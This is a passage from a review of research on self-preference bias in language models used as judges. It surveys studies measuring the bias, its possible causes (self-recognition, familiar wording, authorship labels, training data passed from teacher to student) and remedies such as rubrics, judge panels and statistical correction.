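| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, yet ranked them far higher. This can happen if Terra is a strict judge and gives its competitors even lower scores. Strictness is the judge effect aⱼ in the algebra above. It affects scores but not rankings, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks. The win rate doesn't control for the quality of the answers, so Qwen 3.5 122B's self-preference looks modest by that measure only because its answers were weak.

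Ranks are flawed too, because they leave little room for a highly ranked model to place itself higher. Claude Opus 5 has only the fourth-largest lead of the eight judges, but the others already rank its answers second on average, so its lead could hardly have exceeded one place. Opus may favor itself more than this lead shows, or it may be right that its answers are the best.

The panel can't settle that, because it compares each judge's rankings with those of the other models. A judge that notices a real clinical strength in its own text that the others miss will look biased. Ansari and colleagues had begun a blinded review by physicians but had not finished it when they published. Until they do, the 1.22-place difference shows that judges rank their own text higher than the other models do, but not how much of that difference is error.

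### Two results that point the other way

In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The models strongly preferred model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 89% of the time, while human raters did so 36% of the time. Only 13 people took part, so the human figure is rough. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) note in *Reply to Yu et al* that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, so amateur writing is unlikely to explain the gap.

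The five models that chose had also written the descriptions, so the data show how each model judged its own text and the others'. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data to test whether models favored their own text beyond this general taste. With the effects of writer and judge removed, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.14). The study could reliably detect only a preference of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one may exist. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the underlying counts are public.

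This premium is calculated the same way as the 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues found, and the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so model age doesn't explain the difference. Part of the difference is probably that Awuni's judges compared two models' answers, while Żatuchin's compared a model's text with a human's. In Awuni's study, the other judges' preference for their own families widened the gap by a third, which can't happen with a human opponent because no judge on the panel is from the same family. Without that increase, Awuni's lift would be about 5 points, just above the 4.6 points at the top of Żatuchin's 95% interval.

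Ansari's result is harder to reconcile. A lead of 1.22 places out of a possible seven equals about 17 points of win rate. The study used newer models, clinical answers, and other models as opponents, and no study has varied these factors one at a time.

Yang and colleagues found mixed results across 20 judges. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer to 100 prompts, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Three human experts agreed with this sorting on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. Each judge then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders. Eight judges favored themselves, nine were biased against themselves and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude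 Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

The baseline is how often the judge picks a designated answer in both orders when neither answer is its own. Yang and colleagues count every pair twice, with each answer designated once, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. It corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order, but not for answers that judges in general like or dislike. It therefore can't remove general tastes in style, which is what Yang and colleagues intend it to do.

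The measure therefore compares candidates within one judge, and relies on GPT-5 and Gemini having equalized the candidates' quality. If those two models overlook a trait that most judges reward, a model whose answers have that trait will seem to favor itself, and one whose answers lack it will seem to disfavor itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may really be harder on its own answers, or other judges may reject the same answers just as often. Having all 20 judges vote on the same pairs would show which explanation is right.

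## What causes the preference, and which remedies work

A model's own answer is usually in its own style, uses wording to which the model assigns high probability, and reaches a conclusion the model would reach again. Any of these could cause the model to prefer its own answer, and comparisons of finished answers can't separate their effects. To find the cause, researchers have changed one thing at a time, such as a few words or the label naming the author, and checked whether the model's verdict changed.

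### Training a model to recognize its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 articles from each of XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person and asked, in separate prompts, which summary it had written and which it preferred. The score for each question is the average probability the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no bias toward either summary.

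Next they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the authorship question alone, using 500 of the articles, and tested it on the other 500. Its preference for its own summaries rose along with its recognition of them, even on the collection it had not trained on. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary or the one with more vowels:

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
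|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary (trained on XSUM) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Its own summary (trained on CNN/DailyMail) | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The longer summary (trained on CNN/DailyMail) | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels (trained on CNN/DailyMail) | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

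The controls fall on the same straight line as the other copies, which Panickssery and colleagues take as support for a link between recognition and preference. But the controls also suggest a more mundane explanation. The copy trained on length gave almost the same answers whether the prompt asked about authorship or preference, as if it were still picking by length. The two prompts have nearly the same wording, and both ask for a "1" or a "2". The copy trained on authorship may likewise have kept answering the authorship question when asked for a preference. If so, the training taught it to treat the two questions as the same, and the result is weak evidence about why an ordinary judge favors its own text.

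The evidence from models without fine-tuning is only correlational. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people and other models 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the same XSUM summaries that it claimed as its own. But a model that can't tell who wrote a summary might claim the better one. Panickssery and colleagues checked that fine-tuning had not improved the models' writing, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. They had no human ratings of quality and describe their results as evidence for the causal claim, not proof of it.

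### Familiar wording

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested an explanation that doesn't require a judge to recognize its own text. Judges may favor predictable text, and a model's own text is predictable to it. The study used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. For each pair, Wataoka and colleagues calculated both answers' perplexity under the judge's model, which measures how unpredictable the text is to that model. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with the voters' in each group.

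Four of the six judges favored the low-perplexity answer more strongly than the voters did. The researchers separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the six, the two sets gave similar results, so authorship seemed to have little effect beyond that of perplexity.

This finding connects prompted judges to the likelihood-based metrics that Liu, Moosavi and Lin studied. Those metrics reward low perplexity by design, and a prompted judge's verdict seems to depend partly on perplexity too, although the judge isn't designed that way. Self-preference would then be one case of a broader preference for predictable text, which would also help related models and unrelated models that write similarly. The 61% drop in same-family preference that Awuni and colleagues saw after adding likelihood to their regression fits this account.

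But Wataoka and colleagues sorted existing answers by perplexity instead of altering it, so some other trait could make an answer both predictable and attractive to the judge. They also couldn't get the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured. GPT-4 agreed with voters in 94.5% of the pairs where they chose its answer, but in only 42.5% where they chose the other answer. That gap probably overstates the bias. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so many of its losses may have been close calls or careless votes.

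### Rewriting the answers

If style causes the preference, giving both answers the same style should remove it. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of three other models gives those same answers. After the rewriting, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also fell for two much larger models, which had started at about 2 and 3 points.

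This measure counts random voting as bias. Suppose a weak model's answers should win 30% of the time. If the model votes at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time, and the measure records 20 points of self-preference. Having one strong model rewrite both answers may also have narrowed the gap in quality, which would shrink this error without changing the models' actual preferences. The researchers checked that the rewritten answers kept their meaning, but not that they kept their relative quality.

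In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) made a much smaller change to answers they could mark right or wrong. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, and each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs in which only the other model's answer was right, and had an outside model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

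The swap made judges more likely to choose the right answer. For four judges added as a further check, the accuracies in these pairs were:

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Thirty human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered explanations, and the swap affected judges less when neither answer was their own. This is good evidence that wording contributes to self-preference, but the effect is small. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

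Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. They argue that once the styles match, the judge favors the answer it agrees with. If it chose option C when it answered the question itself, it will tend to favor an answer that chose C.

That doesn't necessarily mean the judge favors its own text, because it might choose C no matter who wrote it. Mahbub and Feng did not compare the paraphrased pairs with another model's wrong answer, the control Roytburg and colleagues used, so the rise doesn't show that style is unimportant. In another of their tests, the judge explained the other model's correct option, and the other model explained the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges then moved away from their original choice and toward the correct option, which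 suggests that they do favor their own writing.

Replacing words with synonyms is an easy remedy and does little harm to the judges' accuracy. When the pairs in which the judge's own answer was right were also counted, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by at most 5.4 points, and fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. But Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's answer. A fair comparison would have to alter both answers, which they did not test.

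### Labeling the author

Naming the author of a text can change a judge's verdict on the same text. Panickssery and colleagues added a model's name to each summary. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. The swap made little difference to GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail and had no effect on Llama 2 on either dataset.

Model names also carry reputations, so Chae and colleagues used only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". The ten judges rated selections of story elements rather than ordinary text. Each model had picked 20 elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, which kept its own phrasing out of the comparison. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about equally without labels.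 They then showed the judge every selection under both labels.

Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale compared with labeling it as another model's, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges showed this effect. Claude Opus 4.7 scored selections labeled as its own higher than it had without labels, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for those labeled as another model's. In a second test with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered its feasibility score.

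Without labels, self-preference was close to zero (0.003 points) after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Including them raised it to 0.18 points, although an analysis that let the effect vary by judge found no significant effect.

Chae and colleagues go too far in taking the blind result as evidence against familiarity. They reason that each model's typical choices should be familiar to it, but they did not measure perplexity, and every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences, so familiar wording had little chance to matter. The blind result fits the idea that self-preference depends largely on phrasing.

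Authorship labels can't explain the preference in blind comparisons, which don't include them. They matter in systems that prompt a model to review "your previous answer", where the easy remedy is to leave the label out.

### Preference passed on through training data

A judge can also favor text by a model that was trained on the judge's own answers. Developers often train a smaller model (the student) on answers written by a stronger one (the teacher). In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

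The leakage score compares how two teachers judge the same two students. Each student's result is the difference between the win rate its own teacher gives it and the average of the two teachers' win rates for it, divided by that average. The score is the mean of the two results. If each student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other does, the average is 50% and the score is 24%. Both teachers judge the same text, so a student's quality alone can't produce a high score.

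With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed a similar pattern, so every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that a student gains nothing from being judged by its own teacher, or neither model may favor its student at all.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students:

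| Who wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model in a different series from the same company | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying because the judge's influence passed through one student into the next with little loss. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because its judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and less consistent verdicts could also lower the score.

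This effect doesn't seem to require recognition. When asked to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did no better than chance. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students' text carried traces of their teachers. When a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so judges evidently have some preference for a teacher's style even when they can't identify the student.

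Choosing a different model as the judge may therefore not be enough. A company might use Gemini to judge a Mistral-based product because the two have different makers, but if the product was trained on Gemini's answers, Gemini is still scoring something close to its own style. Developers often don't disclose what they trained on, and Li and colleagues found no safe level of training data from the judge, since the score rose steadily with its share of the total. Different models can also share components, which *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* suggests as a possible reason for the mutual preference it reports within some families of models that process both images and text.

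### Choosing an unrelated judge

Liu, Moosavi and Lin's advice not to evaluate a model with a metric built on that same model is still a sensible minimum. Dietz and colleagues suggest going further and reserving one family of models for evaluation only. That family's answers would also have to stay out of the training data of every system under test, which an outside evaluator can rarely check. Dietz and colleagues also warn that models trained on overlapping text may still have similar preferences.

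An unrelated judge may also be less accurate. Mahbub and Feng found that DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate overall than Llama-4-Scout, but less accurate on pairs where its own answer was wrong. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama-4-Scout would reduce the bias toward DeepSeek-V3's answers but cause more mistakes on other pairs.

If a related judge is unavoidable, researchers can correct its scores afterward. Li and colleagues tested this on pairs with human verdicts, each including an answer by a student of GPT-4. They measured bias as how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when humans preferred the other, minus how often it rejected the student's answer when humans preferred it. The difference was 17.8 points. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it (18.7), and asking GPT-4 to reason first lowered it to 15.6. The most effective method was to estimate the bias on a separate set of examples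 and adjust the scores, which lowered the difference to 7.3, but this method needs suitable examples for each new use.

### Asking narrower questions

Another remedy is a rubric, a list of specific criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested rubrics on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with written grading criteria, and found that self-preference persisted. The small Gemma-4B model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, and Gemma judges also tended to overrate other Gemma models. The Llama models showed no strong effect.

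Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. A criterion such as "gives the dose in milligrams" leaves less room for taste than "explains the risks clearly". Ansari and colleagues' five broad criteria for clinical answers barely changed how much judges favored their own answers. A rubric therefore helps most where the criteria are concrete. However, someone has to write such criteria for each kind of question, and qualities that are hard to judge yes or no are either left out of the score or remain open to bias.

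### Pooling judges

A panel of judges can dilute the bias of any one judge. Dietz and colleagues propose a majority vote that excludes any judge related to the system being scored, but they did not test it. Different systems would then face different panels, and a system whose strictest judge is excluded would gain an advantage. In direct comparisons, the judges related to either system have to be excluded. If the panel has one judge from each of four model families, comparing systems from two of those families leaves only two judges, which can tie.

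*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests a milder remedy, which gives a judge's vote less weight when the judge assigns the text a high probability. This would also cover models whose relation to the judge is unknown, since the weight depends on the text instead of the model's name. But it needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and Wataoka and colleagues did not test it.

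Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tested a statistical correction. They started from Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win raises a player's rating, and an unexpected win raises it more:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change in rating. In UDA, a small neural network compares both answers with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It then sets K for that comparison and replaces the 1 or 0 with a value in between, so a suspicious win can count for less. Zhang and colleagues trained the network without human ratings, by pulling each judge's ratings toward the average of all ten judges.

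On 100 new prompts, the correction raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812, a real improvement for someone who can run only one judge. Averaging the ten judges' uncorrected scores gave a higher correlation of 0.89, so anyone who can run the whole panel does better by averaging it. All of these correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten models.

Agreement among judges is also a poor guide to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.510, below its starting value. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a preference most judges share, such as one for long answers. Averaging across judges doesn't remove a shared preference either. Nearly all the models in Laurito's study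 preferred model-written product descriptions to human ones, and adding more such models to a panel would only make that result look more certain.
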